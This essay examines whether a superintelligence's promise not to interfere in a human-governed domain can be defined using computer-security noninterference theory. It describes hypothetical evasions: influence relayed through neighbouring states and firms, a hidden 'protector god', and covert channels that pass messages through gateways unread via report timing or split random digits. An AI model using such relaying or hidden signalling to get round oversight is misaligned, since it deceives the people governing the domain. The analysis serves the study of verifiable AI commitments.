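# Intransitive noninterference and influence relayed through third parties: can a superintelligence keep out of a human domain if others carry its influence in?

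## What a promise of non-interference would cover

A promise of non-interference commits a powerful party to leaving some part of the world to the people who govern it. States have long made such promises to one another, and writers on artificial intelligence have imagined similar arrangements with a superintelligence, an AI system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. The promise might protect a territory, an institution such as a parliament, or a set of decisions such as who may own land. The term *human domain* covers all of these and means anything that humans are to govern without AI interference.

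A superintelligence could stay out of a country, sending no messages and running no machines there, and still shape the country's laws through a neighbouring state, a company or another AI system. *Relayed influence* is influence that reaches the human domain through somebody else's actions. Whether a promise of non-interference covers it depends on the wording. Computer security has exact definitions for the possible wordings, because its engineers had to settle when one user of a shared machine affects another.

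### Zones and bargains

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sketched something close to a map of human domains. His "libertarian utopia" scenario divides Earth into three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain robot-controlled factories and computing facilities but no biological life, and many competing superintelligences live there. In mixed zones, humans, robots, uploaded minds and hybrids of all three mingle. Human-only zones ban machines with general intelligence at or above the human level, as well as technologically enhanced people. Life there resembles life today, except that poverty is mostly gone and most diseases have cures.

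These zones rest on property law. The superintelligences have agreed among themselves on a system whose only rule is the protection of private property, and humans hold property under it too. Early on, groups of humans banded together and forbade the sale of property to non-humans in their zones. So the border of a human-only zone is a rule about who may be present and who may buy. It doesn't cover what the people inside hear or who has been talking to their neighbours.

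Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last. He sees no reason why the balance among several superintelligences should hold for millennia, or why machines should respect the property of people they do not need. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AIs would respect humans for having given rise to them, but Tegmark answers that humans owe their existence to their DNA and still thwart its goals with birth control. Even if the machines did respect property, he argues, they could persuade people to sell land in return for a life of luxury, and in the human-only zones they could "entice humans to launch political campaigns" for allowing land sales. Even a committed opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child. The campaigners would be human residents acting lawfully in their own zone, and if they won, the rule that created the zone would be repealed.

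Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised two other scenarios from the book for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In both, a superintelligence limits its interference. The "gatekeeper" aims to interfere only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. The "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People under a protector god would sincerely report that nobody was interfering with them, so their testimony would be poor evidence that a promise of non-interference had been kept.

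Other proposals rely on bargains instead of borders. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein model humans and a capable AI with its own goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with mutual peace than mutual attack. In their illustration, mutual peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack 1,000, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the opponent nothing. A contract not to attack would not help, because nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke it by destroying or disempowering humanity, no court would remain to hear the case, and there might be nobody left to bring it.

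Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, which corporations already have. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, and the parties can repeat them. If each trade brings each side 3, then after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 available from an attack, so both do better by continuing to trade. These numbers are illustrative and leave out discounting. Salib and Goldstein also accept that the incentive would disappear if an AI were powerful enough to win with trivial losses and had no use for human labour, because it would then gain nothing from trade.

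They point out that parties to a contract cannot credibly commit not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce it. They analyse the case of destruction, but capture also matters for human domains, because a patient party with money and good arguments could capture a legislature without attacking anyone.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, defended a variant of Salib and Goldstein's argument in a February 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. His version doesn't require AIs to keep wanting human labour. He argues that even if humans lived entirely off what they own, AIs would leave it alone, because seizing it would make all property less secure. He points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up roughly a trillion dollars of Alaskan property, but they hold back partly because everybody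 would then wonder who was next. He argues that AIs would have the same worry, since each can expect newer models to make it obsolete. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could respect the property only of those who still contribute, which would exclude humans. Assadi replied that the AIs contributing now will also stop being useful one day, and will have savings to protect.

### Would a superintelligence honour the limits?

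Sceptics think AIs could respect one another's property while ignoring that of humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to a farmer whom nobody considers a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. AIs might also be able to trust one another in ways humans cannot share, by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI to represent them both. Humans would be unable to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Assadi's argument depends on other AIs being alarmed by a seizure of human property, and on this view they would not be.

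The same page has a thought experiment about a city governed by mice. By law, the mice own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. If Anyone Builds It predicts that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could say when or how. This wouldn't require a revolt, because a resident could scatter crumbs on one square of the board and the mice would choose the law he wanted, leaving the city's constitution intact.

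Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts the sceptics' assumption of a superintelligence that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, but disputes the conclusion they draw from it. In Thompson's first example, a machine needs zinc and can either buy it from humans or steal it. It gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade and least from punished theft, so it trades as long as humans can credibly punish it. Thompson then removes humanity's protections one at a time. Without punishment, competition between rival superintelligences still limits theft, because people flee from the greediest. If people cannot flee, a single ruler with a long view takes some of their output and leaves the rest, since what it can take next year depends on what they produce. If the machine has no long-term stake, humans can refuse to produce more than they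 need to live, which gives it a reason to pay in advance. The worst outcome occurs only if humans have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the machine is also short-sighted.

This has some force as a reply to predictions of extinction. It offers much less to anyone who wants a human domain left alone, because the well-behaved machine in Thompson's third case is what he calls a rational autocrat, and people under an autocrat do not govern themselves. His model concerns how much the machine takes, but a superintelligence could take nothing from a country and still decide its laws.

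Nobody has settled whether a superintelligence would keep a promise. The wording makes no difference if it would break any promise, but nearly everything depends on the wording if it keeps its promises to the letter. The proposals give little detail about that wording.

### What the proposals leave out

None of these coexistence proposals forbids a superintelligence from influencing a human domain through third parties, and a proposal that does is hard to find. The closest is a legal duty that Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching to AI rights, a ban on "indirect self-empowerment via investments in political influence or weapons". The ban is meant to stop a moderately powerful AI from becoming one that nobody can restrain. They would base the penalty on how useful the violation was to an AI seeking that kind of power, since a violation will often do no immediate harm.

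"Indirect" in that duty means that the AI gains power by buying influence instead of improving its own abilities. It doesn't describe how influence enters a particular country. A superintelligence that gave a neighbouring government free and excellent advice, and left it to act on that advice, might not have invested in anything. It might also want the law for reasons that have little to do with its own power. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on the broader question of political rights for AIs, such as the right to make campaign contributions.

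*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how a developer intends an AI system to behave. A government and its developers would make the promise, and the paper acknowledges that the training techniques sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour.

The diplomats who drafted the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in the 1960s, by contrast, anticipated indirect transfers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed agreement between states, quotes the treaty, in which the nuclear powers undertook not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone "directly, or indirectly". They also undertook not to assist, encourage or induce other states to make them. But "indirectly" is harder to apply to influence than to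 a warhead, because an idea that passes through two governments, unlike a warhead, may change at each step, and each government may have had its own reasons for adopting it.

### Noninterference in words

The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced *noninterference* in 1982. Earlier security rules mostly specified which users could read or write which files, and a system could follow such rules exactly and still be plainly insecure. Noninterference instead constrains the result, whatever the mechanism. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does changes what the second observes.

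Suppose an intelligence officer and a clerk share a computer. The officer does not interfere with the clerk if the clerk's screen shows the same thing whatever the officer types, including when the officer types nothing. If the officer's typing changes even one character on that screen, the officer has interfered, even if the clerk doesn't know the officer exists. The protector god fails this test however well it hides, because the people who doubt its existence see a world that its choices have altered.

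The test also covers everything the officer could type, not just what he typed on a given day. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies a similar idea from political philosophy to the governance of superintelligence. Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, the absence of any agent's capacity for arbitrary interference, whether or not the agent ever uses it. By this standard, a superintelligence that could rewrite a country's laws dominates that country even if it behaves perfectly. Building a computer to satisfy noninterference removes the capacity to interfere, but a superintelligence that only promises not to interfere still has that capacity. Modeling the promise on noninterference therefore gives it the precision of the test without making interference impossible.

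Most systems have more than two parties, some of whom ought to affect others. A *policy* lists which parties may directly affect which others. It can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each party and an arrow for each permitted direct effect. In a *transitive policy*, if S may affect K and K may affect H, then S may affect H too. *Intransitive noninterference* is the property that one party affects another only through permitted intermediaries. It lets a designer forbid the arrow from S to H but still allow S to affect H through a particular intermediary.

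### A law in H

The rest of the argument uses one example. S is a superintelligence, and H is a human domain, say a small country with an elected parliament. S wants H to adopt a law, perhaps one that opens H's land to outside buyers, as in Tegmark's scenario. S has promised not to interfere in H and never contacts it.

Four other parties also have dealings with H. K is a neighbouring state that trades with H and takes S's advice on economic policy. F is a firm that buys services from S and employs lobbyists in H's capital. A is another AI system that people in H consult, and it has made no promise to anyone. G is a *gateway*, an intermediary named in the promise as a permitted route into H. G might be a public office where human officials receive scientific findings and warnings from S and decide what to pass on.

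In the graph, arrows run from S to K, F, A and G, and from each of those four to H. The arrow from S to H is missing. One day K offers H a trade deal on condition that the law passes, or F's lobbyists start to press for it, or A recommends it to everybody who asks. S has still not contacted H. Whether it has kept its promise depends on which of three promises it made:

- In a *direct-only commitment*, S promises not to act on H itself, and the promise leaves third parties out.
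- In a *named-channel commitment*, S promises that its influence will reach H only through listed gateways, which in this example means G.
- In an *end-to-end commitment*, S promises that none of its influence will reach H by any route, however many parties it passes through.

| What happens | Direct-only | Named-channel | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| S writes to members of H's parliament | broken | broken | broken |
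| S persuades K, F or A to press for the law | kept | broken | broken |
| S sends a report through G, and parliament acts on it | kept | kept | broken |
| K presses for the law for reasons S had no part in | kept | kept | kept |

K's pressure looks the same to H whether or not S is behind it. The same ambassador arrives with the same offer, and H may have no way to find out how K came to make it. If K has run its economy on S's advice for ten years, almost anything K does will carry some trace of S, so S could hardly keep an end-to-end commitment to H without also cutting off K.

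## Banning all influence or only unmediated influence: the two formal definitions

Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference fits an end-to-end commitment, but it cannot describe a promise that lets S reach H through the gateway G. For that, computer scientists use a second definition, which Thomas Haigh and William Young published in 1986. Both definitions test whether H would observe any difference if some of S's actions were removed, but they differ in which actions are removed.

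### A machine and its history

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, compared the two definitions on a simple model of a computer. The machine starts in a known state, and its state changes only when a party acts. Parties act one at a time, and each action belongs to exactly one party. A function called *step* gives the state that follows each action, and a function called *output* gives the result that the party that acted receives. The machine is deterministic, so the starting state and the list of actions so far determine its current state.

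In the policy's graph, S → G stands for the arrow from S to G. Every party has an arrow to itself, and a missing arrow represents a prohibition.

Now take any sequence of actions and call it α. Goguen and Meseguer's test uses a function called *purge*:

- purge(α, H) is what remains of α after one deletes every action by a party that has no arrow to H.

The machine keeps to the policy, as far as H is concerned, if for every sequence α

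view_H(α) = view_H(purge(α, H)),

where view_H(α) is what H would see after α. Suppose K has an arrow to H and S has none. From the sequence "S, K, S, K", purge leaves "K, K", and H must see the same after both. Rushby describes this as an experiment by H, which acts, looks at the result and tries to learn something about the past. If any such experiment can tell the full sequence from the purged one, some party without an arrow to H has interfered.

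Watching H for a year would settle very little, because the equation has to hold for every sequence and only one occurs in that time. An analyst therefore has to work from a description of the machine.

Goguen and Meseguer's test suits the original problem of military computer security. Documents are unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and information may flow from lower levels to higher ones but never the other way. Such a policy is transitive, and Rushby proved that every transitive policy amounts to a scheme of clearances like this one, though the levels need not all fall in a single order. Under a transitive policy, any party that can reach H through others already has permission to affect H directly, so there are no gateways.

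### Why the purge test rules out gateways

Rushby's leading example of a policy with gateways is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Plaintext arrives at the device's Red side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, Crypto. The header must stay readable because the network's switches need the address, so it goes through another unit, Bypass. The Black side rejoins the header and body and sends them out. The designer wants Crypto and Bypass to be the only ways from Red to Black, so the policy includes the arrows Red → Crypto, Red → Bypass, Crypto → Black and Bypass → Black, but not Red → Black.

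The arrows don't specify what Crypto and Bypass do with a message. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2018) explains that Crypto has to encrypt everything it puts out, and Bypass has to check the structure and content of the headers. Designers keep these two units simple enough to verify. They don't need to trust Red, which may contain malicious software, because everything that leaves Red has to pass through one of these two trusted units.

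Goguen and Meseguer's original paper suggested writing such a policy this way, without the direct arrow. Rushby showed that their test then does not capture the policy as intended. Red has no arrow to Black, so purge deletes everything Red does, and Black must see no difference. But every message Black sends originates with Red, so only a device that sent nothing could pass. Adding the arrow Red → Black would be no better, because it would let Red put plaintext straight onto the network.

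Eggert and colleagues describe a smaller machine with the same problem. Using the running example's letters, it stores one bit recording whether S has ever acted. G sees the bit at once, but H sees it only after G acts, which is how a gateway should work. Yet the machine fails, because H sees a 1 after "S, G" but a 0 after the purged sequence "G".

Rushby then looked for a machine that could pass the purge test with the arrows A → B and B → C and no arrow from A to C. In the only plausible one he found, B has two isolated halves. A affects one half, and the other half affects C. He argued that it is more natural to draw the halves as separate parties, B1 and B2. The new policy is trivially transitive, because no chain from A to C remains. He concluded that the purge test has no useful reading for an intransitive policy.

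Put K in the place of B. One part of K's government would take S's advice on the economy, another part would conduct relations with H, and nothing that the economists learned could reach the diplomats. K's trade negotiators would have to bargain with H without knowing what K's own economic plan was. (Whether any promise is worth that price is a matter for a later section.)

Even a split of this kind can fail to stop K from relaying S's influence. Zhang (2010), in *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference*, describes a machine with three users that works like a set of lights and buttons. S's button switches a light that K can see, and K's button switches a light that H can see. H's light depends only on how often K has pressed, so deleting all of S's presses changes nothing H sees, and the machine passes the purge test. Inside the machine, K consists of two isolated halves, as Rushby required,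 but the person at K's desk can still relay S's influence to H by looking at K's light and deciding whether to press.

The purge test misses this because it removes S's actions but leaves K's in place, as though K would have done the same anyway. This assumption matters a great deal for a promise about relayed influence. If an analyst enters "K offers H a trade deal on condition that the law passes" as a given action, S passes the test even if it talked K into the offer. To detect S's influence, the analyst has to include K's decision-making in the machine. K's action then becomes "K settles its policy towards H", and the machine's description includes which policy follows from which advice. If the analyst then deletes S's advice, K settles on a different policy and H sees the difference.

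### Haigh and Young's repair

Goguen and Meseguer themselves noticed the problem with gateways and added several extensions in a second paper in 1984. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first really satisfactory treatment. They realised that whether S's action is allowed to affect H depends on what other parties do afterwards, so one has to look at the rest of the sequence before deciding whether to delete the action.

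The definition needs two functions. The first, *sources*, collects the parties from which a permitted route to H runs through a given stretch of actions. It works backwards from the end:

- For an empty sequence, sources contains only H.
- To add an action at the front of a sequence, check whether the party that took it has an arrow to anybody already in the set. If it does, add that party. If not, leave the set alone.

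The other function, *ipurge* (for "intransitive purge"), decides which actions stay:

- An action stays if the party that took it belongs to the sources of the stretch that begins with that action. Otherwise ipurge deletes it.

The machine satisfies the policy if view_H(α) = view_H(ipurge(α, H)) for every sequence α. This is the old test with a different deletion rule. Eggert and colleagues describe what remains after deletion as the largest part of the sequence that could belong to a permitted chain of effects ending at H.

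Three actions are enough to show the difference. Under a policy with the arrows S → G and G → H, S acts, then G acts, then S acts again. The table covers these actions from last to first.

| Action | Parties with a route to H afterwards | Arrow from the actor to one of them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S's second action | H | none | deleted |
| G's action | H | G → H | kept, and G joins the set |
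| S's first action | H and G | S → G | kept, and S joins the set |

So ipurge leaves "S, G", whereas purge would leave only "G". *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) uses the same sequence, with a high-security user as S, a downgrader who releases secrets as G, and a low-security user as H. Under the purge test, the low-security user could never learn that the high-security user had done anything, even after the downgrader had decided to release that information. Under the ipurge test, the low-security user may learn of the high-security user's first action. The second action correctly stays hidden, since nobody has released it.

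In the running example, S might send G's officials a report on a crop disease, the officials pass a summary to Parliament, and S then sends the officials a report on land reform. Parliament's behaviour is allowed to reflect the crop disease report, but not the land reform report until G acts again.

This definition depends on the order of actions and ignores their content. From "G, S" ipurge deletes S's action, because nothing comes after it. From "S, S, S, G" it deletes nothing, because a single action by G is enough to keep everything S did before it. Van der Meyden argues that the definition therefore permits some effects that nobody meant to allow, which the next section discusses.

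The two tests give the same result for a transitive policy. Any party with a chain of arrows to H also has a direct arrow to H, so purge and ipurge delete the same actions. Rushby called it a historical accident that the transitive theory came first, and recommended treating Haigh and Young's definition as the general one.

### Checking a machine one step at a time

Both tests cover every possible sequence of actions, and there are infinitely many. Rushby's *unwinding theorem* replaces them with conditions on single steps. The analyst first sorts the machine's states, for each party, into groups that look the same to that party, and then checks three things:

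- **Output consistency.** If two states look the same to a party, its own actions give it the same results in both.
- **Local respect.** An action by a party with no arrow to H leaves H's view as it was.
- **Weak step consistency.** If two states look the same to H and also to the party that acts, they still look the same to H after the action.

The last condition means that when K acts, the change in what H sees may depend only on what H or K could already see. The theorem for the purge test has a stricter version, in which the change may depend only on what H could already see.

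Rushby illustrates the difference with a machine that adds numbers. One party stores a 1 and another stores a 2. A third, the adder, reads both numbers and writes their sum in a register, and a fourth, the reader, reads that register. The policy has arrows from the first two parties to the adder and from the adder to the reader. The machine obeys this policy and meets the weak condition, because the sum depends on numbers the adder could see. It fails the strict condition, because what the reader could already see does not determine the sum. In an insecure variant, the reader looks up the two stored numbers itself, which violates local respect.

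Haigh and Young had kept the strict condition in their unwinding theorem. Rushby adopted their definition of security but argued that their theorem was probably either false or true of very few systems. He proved his own version and checked the proof by computer.

He also worked out what the conditions mean for ordinary file permissions. S may write to files that G reads, and G may write to files that H reads, as long as S cannot write to any file that H reads. The corresponding result for the purge test also requires that, if G may affect H, H can read everything that G reads. H could then read the files S writes for G, so S's messages would reach H with no gateway in between.

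Any machine that meets Rushby's conditions is secure, but Zhang pointed out in 2010 that a machine can fail them and still satisfy Haigh and Young's definition of security. Eggert and colleagues later found conditions that hold for exactly the secure machines. They also showed that a computer can check any finite machine against either test in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the machine.

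Engineers have applied this theory to real systems. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) cites several large projects that proved that such policies hold for separation kernels, the small operating system cores that keep programs on shared hardware apart. One well-known proof covers seL4, a kernel of about 8,830 lines of C. According to Zhang's *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026), Toby Murray and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that the code itself satisfies a variant of intransitive noninterference.

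Nobody could give a proof like that for K, because it would need a complete list of K's possible states and a rule for how its government moves between them. The definitions can still make a promise precise, but H would have to judge whether S was keeping it from weaker evidence.

### Two senses of "transitive"

In computer security, "transitive" describes permissions. If a transitive policy includes the arrows S → K and K → H, it must also include S → H, so S may write to H's parliament directly. A "transitive promise" of non-interference usually means the reverse, a stricter ban that also covers S's influence on H through K.

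The security usage goes back to a 1976 argument by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, which *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled* (Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2021) quotes. She argued that if a policy lets a value move from A to B, and lets values move from B to C, the value may go on to C, so forbidding the flow from A to C would be inconsistent. This is persuasive if a value that reaches B becomes simply one of B's values, regardless of its origin.

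People often want a rule based on where information originated. Ahmadpanah and colleagues mention a social network whose users let friends, but not friends of friends, see their personal data. Yi Lu and Chenyi Zhang formally defined such rules in 2020 and called the definition *nontransitive noninterference*. If there are arrows from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Charlie but none from Alice to Charlie, none of Alice's information may reach Charlie by any route, though Bob may still talk to Charlie. In the standard example, Bob has one item from Alice and one of his own, and he may send Charlie only his own.

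The test for this property compares two runs of the same program. Everything that may affect Charlie, including Bob's data, starts the same in both runs, while Alice's data can differ. Charlie's data must end the same in both. Bob's code runs afresh each time, so the comparison includes whatever Bob does in response to Alice. This avoids the problem with Zhang's lights and buttons, where the test held K's actions fixed.

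Ahmadpanah and colleagues proved that any nontransitive policy can be turned into an ordinary transitive one by giving each party two labels, one for the data it starts with and one for the data it ends up with. Alice's starting data may flow into Bob's final data, and Bob's starting data may flow into Charlie's final data, but Alice's starting data may not. This resembles Rushby's split of B into halves, except that it divides the data by origin instead of dividing Bob. Bob can read Alice's messages and think about them, as long as what he sends to Charlie does not depend on them.

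"Intransitive" and "nontransitive" are easily confused names for opposite readings of the same arrows. Intransitive noninterference lets A influence C through B, and nontransitive noninterference forbids it. Van der Meyden calls it peculiar that a "noninterference policy" is a list of permitted interferences, and notes that "intransitive" means only that the policy is not assumed to be transitive.

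Work on AI agents also uses "transitive" for tracking that reaches through chains. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent can read classified files and send email, and an attacker tries to trick it into sending secrets out. One policy marks untrusted and sensitive data and computes "transitive taint propagation", spreading the marks to everything that depends on the data. The system blocks an email if both untrusted and sensitive material have flowed into it. None of the attacks in five trials succeeded.

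### The three commitments as deletion tests

The three promises that S might make to H correspond to three ways of deleting S's actions. In each, the decisions of K, F and A should be modeled as part of the machine, so that deleting S's advice changes what they do.

For an end-to-end commitment, the purge test has no arrow from S to H and deletes everything S has ever done. Nontransitive noninterference expresses the same ban, with the advantage that its comparison includes third parties' reactions from the start.

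To test a named-channel commitment, one deletes everything S has done except what came before an action by G. This is the ipurge test with the arrows S → G and G → H. K also takes advice from S and bargains with H, but if the policy listed both S → K and K → H, ipurge would treat K as a gateway just like G. The policy must keep K → H, because K may deal with H for reasons of its own, so it must omit S → K.

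If that policy applied to everyone, it would forbid S from affecting K at all. A promise to H can be narrower, because only what H sees needs testing. S may then advise K on its railways, as long as H would see the same thing if S had kept quiet.

A more natural rule is that S may advise K and K may bargain with H, but only G may carry S's influence into H. A list of arrows cannot express this rule, which needs a list of permitted paths. Zhang suggested in 2026 that the nontransitive framework might accommodate policies in which a designer specifies both the arrows and the permitted paths.

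For a direct-only commitment, S has an arrow to everyone except H, so every third party that deals with H counts as a gateway. The test is again ipurge, with K, F and A treated the same way as G. The table shows what each test leaves of some short sequences. S keeps the commitment if H would see the same thing after what is left as after the full sequence.

| What happens | End-to-end | Named-channel | Direct-only |
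|---|---|---|---|
| S | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| S, K | K | K | S, K |
| S, G | G | S, G | S, G |
| S, K, S | K | K | S, K |
| S, G, S | G | S, G | S, G |

The three commitments would be equivalent if S and H were the only agents, but they differ once anyone else acts. Suppose S persuades K to demand the land law, and K demands it. Under the end-to-end and named-channel tests, we remove S's persuasion and work out what K would have done. S has kept its promise if K would have made the same demand anyway, and has broken it otherwise. Under the direct-only test, we remove nothing and compare the sequence "S, K" with itself, so S passes whatever it told K and whatever K did to H.

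A direct-only commitment forbids S to write to members of parliament. The test applies to every sequence of actions, including one that ends right after S's letter, when H must see no trace of it. But the commitment covers only what S has done since a third party last acted. If S briefs K's ministers and K's ambassador calls on H's government five minutes later, the commitment covers the briefing only until that call.

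## What an intermediary can pass on without knowing it

A named-channel commitment lets S influence H through the gateway G, on the understanding that G's officials will screen what S sends. But they can screen only what they know about. Van der Meyden described a machine that passes Haigh and Young's test even though the receiver gets information that no gateway ever had.

### The order of two reports

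In his example, two sources each report to their own gateway, and both gateways report to the same receiver. Suppose the receiver is H, the sources are S and a second superintelligence, T, and the gateways, G1 and G2, are honest. The policy allows only S → G1, T → G2, G1 → H and G2 → H.

One day S files a report, then T files one, then G1 releases S's report and G2 releases T's, which gives the sequence "S, T, G1, G2". On another day T files first, which gives "T, S, G1, G2". The ipurge function deletes nothing from either sequence, because each report comes before a release by its own gateway, and it keeps the actions in their original order. The purged sequences therefore differ, so the test allows H to see a difference between them. In van der Meyden's machine, H's screen lists the actions in order, so H knows whether S or T reported first.

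Neither gateway knows this. G1's officials saw S's report arrive and released it, and G2's officials did the same with T's. Each office's own record is the same on both days. Even if the officials compared their complete records in the evening, they couldn't work out the order. H has learned something that cannot have come from G1 or G2, although the policy gives H no other source.

Shared equipment could cause a leak like this. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues) notes that components often share hardware to save money, which can make it hard to see whether a system still obeys its graph. Suppose both offices keep their reports in one archive, which numbers them as they arrive. The officials' screens hide the numbers, but the copies that parliament receives show them. Parliament could then tell which report arrived first, even if the officials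 had read every word of both.

S could use the order as a signal. If T files at ten every morning, S can file at nine to mean "yes" and at eleven to mean "no", and anyone in H who knows the code receives one bit a day. That is about 45 characters of text a year, enough for a short instruction. G1 would find nothing to object to in the reports themselves.

### What the gateways know between them

Van der Meyden's objection rests on a principle about knowledge. A group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if somebody could deduce it by putting together everything the members know. If G1 knows that a parcel came from S or T, and G2 knows that T sent no parcels, then they have distributed knowledge that S sent it, even if they never speak. His principle is that whatever a party knows about others must be distributed knowledge among the parties with an arrow to it. For H, this means

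K_H p ⇒ D_{G1,G2} p.

The left side says that H knows p, meaning that p is true in every sequence of actions that would look to H just like the actual one. The right side says that p is true in every sequence that would look just like the actual one to both G1 and G2. If p is "S reported before T", the left side is true and the right side is false on the first day.

The example depends on the gateways having no common clock. If the officials stamped each report with the time, their combined records would reveal the order. They could also learn the order by sharing information as events happen. Chong and van der Meyden (2014), in *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, distinguish what a group could work out by pooling its records afterwards from what it would know if its members shared everything at each step. Two people who each see only their own actions cannot work out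 later who acted first, but they would know if they had been in contact throughout. With a common clock, the two kinds of group knowledge are the same. H can therefore close this particular gap easily by giving its gateways synchronised clocks and having them confer before they release anything.

Van der Meyden's principle can hold even when the gateways have screened nothing. Suppose S may report to both G1 and G2. It sends G1 a table of measurements whose last digits are random, and sends G2 another table whose last digits are those same random digits with a message added to them. Each table looks like ordinary noisy data. Both gateways forward their tables to parliament, where someone subtracts one set of digits from the other and reads the message. The principle is satisfied because the two gateways could have decoded the message together, even though neither had any reason to suspect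 there was one.

### Forwarding an attachment unread

To enforce the principle more closely, van der Meyden defined two stricter properties. The first is *TA-security*, where TA stands for the transmission of information about actions. It works by keeping a file for each party, containing the most that this party could know under the policy. The file ta_u for a party u follows three rules:

- Before anybody has acted, ta_u is empty.
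- If a party with no arrow to u acts, ta_u stays the same.
- If a party v with an arrow to u performs an action a, then ta_u becomes (ta_u, ta_v, a), with both files as they stood just before the action.

Whenever v acts, u may learn both that v acted and everything v could have known at the time. A machine is TA-secure if, for every party u, any two sequences that produce the same file ta_u also look the same to u.

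After "S, T", G1's file records that S acted, G2's file records that T acted, and H's file is empty. G1 then releases its report, which copies G1's file into H's, and G2 does the same. If the day starts with "T, S" instead, the same releases give H exactly the same file, so H must see the same thing on both days. H may still learn whether G1 or G2 released its report first, since it deals with both of them directly.

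Eggert and colleagues proved that TA-security is equivalent to Haigh and Young's property plus a rule about order. The rule covers any two consecutive actions where neither H nor anyone who acts from then on can see both directly. H must not be able to tell which of the two came first. If S and T both reported to a single gateway, its officials would have seen which report came first, and TA-security would let them pass that on.

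A TA-secure gateway can relay things it has never looked at. Van der Meyden gives the example of forwarding an email attachment without opening it. TA-security allows this because the forwarder had permission to read the attachment. His other property, *TO-security* (for "transmission of information about observations"), forbids it. Its definition replaces ta_v in the third rule with v's view, the full record of what v has actually done and seen.

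Eggert and colleagues show the difference with a variant of their one-bit machine. Once G has acted, H still learns whether S has ever acted, but G's screen now always shows 0. The machine is TA-secure, because the policy allows G to know about S's action. But it isn't TO-secure, because G's record is the same whether or not S acted, so G passes on information it doesn't have.

This difference could be large for a promise by a superintelligence. S might send G a two-page summary with a 40,000-page annex, or a piece of software for H's ministries to run. If the officials read the summary and forward the rest, S has in effect written to H directly, with a short delay. This would pass Haigh and Young's test and satisfy TA-security. Only TO-security would require the officials to open the files.

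Even opening them might not be enough. In van der Meyden's logic, each party remembers everything it has seen and knows everything that follows from it. Officials who scrolled through all 40,000 pages would have the whole annex in their view, so under TO-security they would count as knowing whatever it implies. Officials reading a superintelligence's work would miss much of that, perhaps including how a particular argument will affect a particular minister.

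Computer scientists call the purge test P-security and the ipurge test IP-security. Any machine that is P-secure is also TO-secure, any TO-secure machine is TA-secure, and any TA-secure machine is IP-secure:

P ⇒ TO ⇒ TA ⇒ IP.

For a transitive policy all four are equivalent. For other policies none of these implications runs backwards.

| Property | What H's view may depend on | Can a computer check any finite machine? |
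|---|---|---|
| P-security | actions by parties with an arrow to H | yes |
| TO-security | those actions, and what the parties had seen when they acted | no |
| TA-security | those actions, and what the parties could have known when they acted | yes |
| IP-security | every action on a permitted chain to H, in the original order | yes |

### Influence that leaves no evidence

All four definitions assume a deterministic machine, but governments and voters are at least partly unpredictable. Noninterference might mean that H cannot deduce anything about what S did, or that what S did had no effect on H. The deterministic theory could treat these as one idea, but *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2012) distinguishes them when a system is unpredictable.

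One of their machines satisfies the first meaning and violates the second. In the running example's letters, S's action at one point influences whether H next sees a 0 or a 1. But the machine also behaves randomly, so anything H sees could have come about without S, and H can never deduce that S acted. Similarly, S could tip an election that might have gone either way, and nobody would find the result surprising. A promise about influence has to use the second meaning. Engelhardt and colleagues adopt a remedy from earlier work: they apply the test from every state the machine can reach, as well as from its starting state, so that it detects the effect from the point where S's action matters.

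They also found that an analyst can ignore collusion, in which parties share information through channels outside the system, only if the system is deterministic. In a nondeterministic system, the parties may be able to deduce more by sharing information as they go along than by waiting until the end. K's diplomats, F's lobbyists and G's officials regularly meet at receptions, so any model of H would need the harder version of the theory, which allows for collusion.

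### What a computer can check

Eggert and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for checking P-security (the purge test), IP-security (the ipurge test) and TA-security. For IP-security, the program runs two copies of the machine side by side. One copy has performed an extra action that H should not be able to detect, and the program searches for a continuation after which H would see a difference between the copies. For TA-security, it also compares copies that have performed two neighbouring actions in opposite orders. If the machine is insecure, the search produces an example of the leak. The running time of the original algorithms grows with the square of the number of states for P-security and with the cube for the other two. A longer version of the paper improved these bounds.

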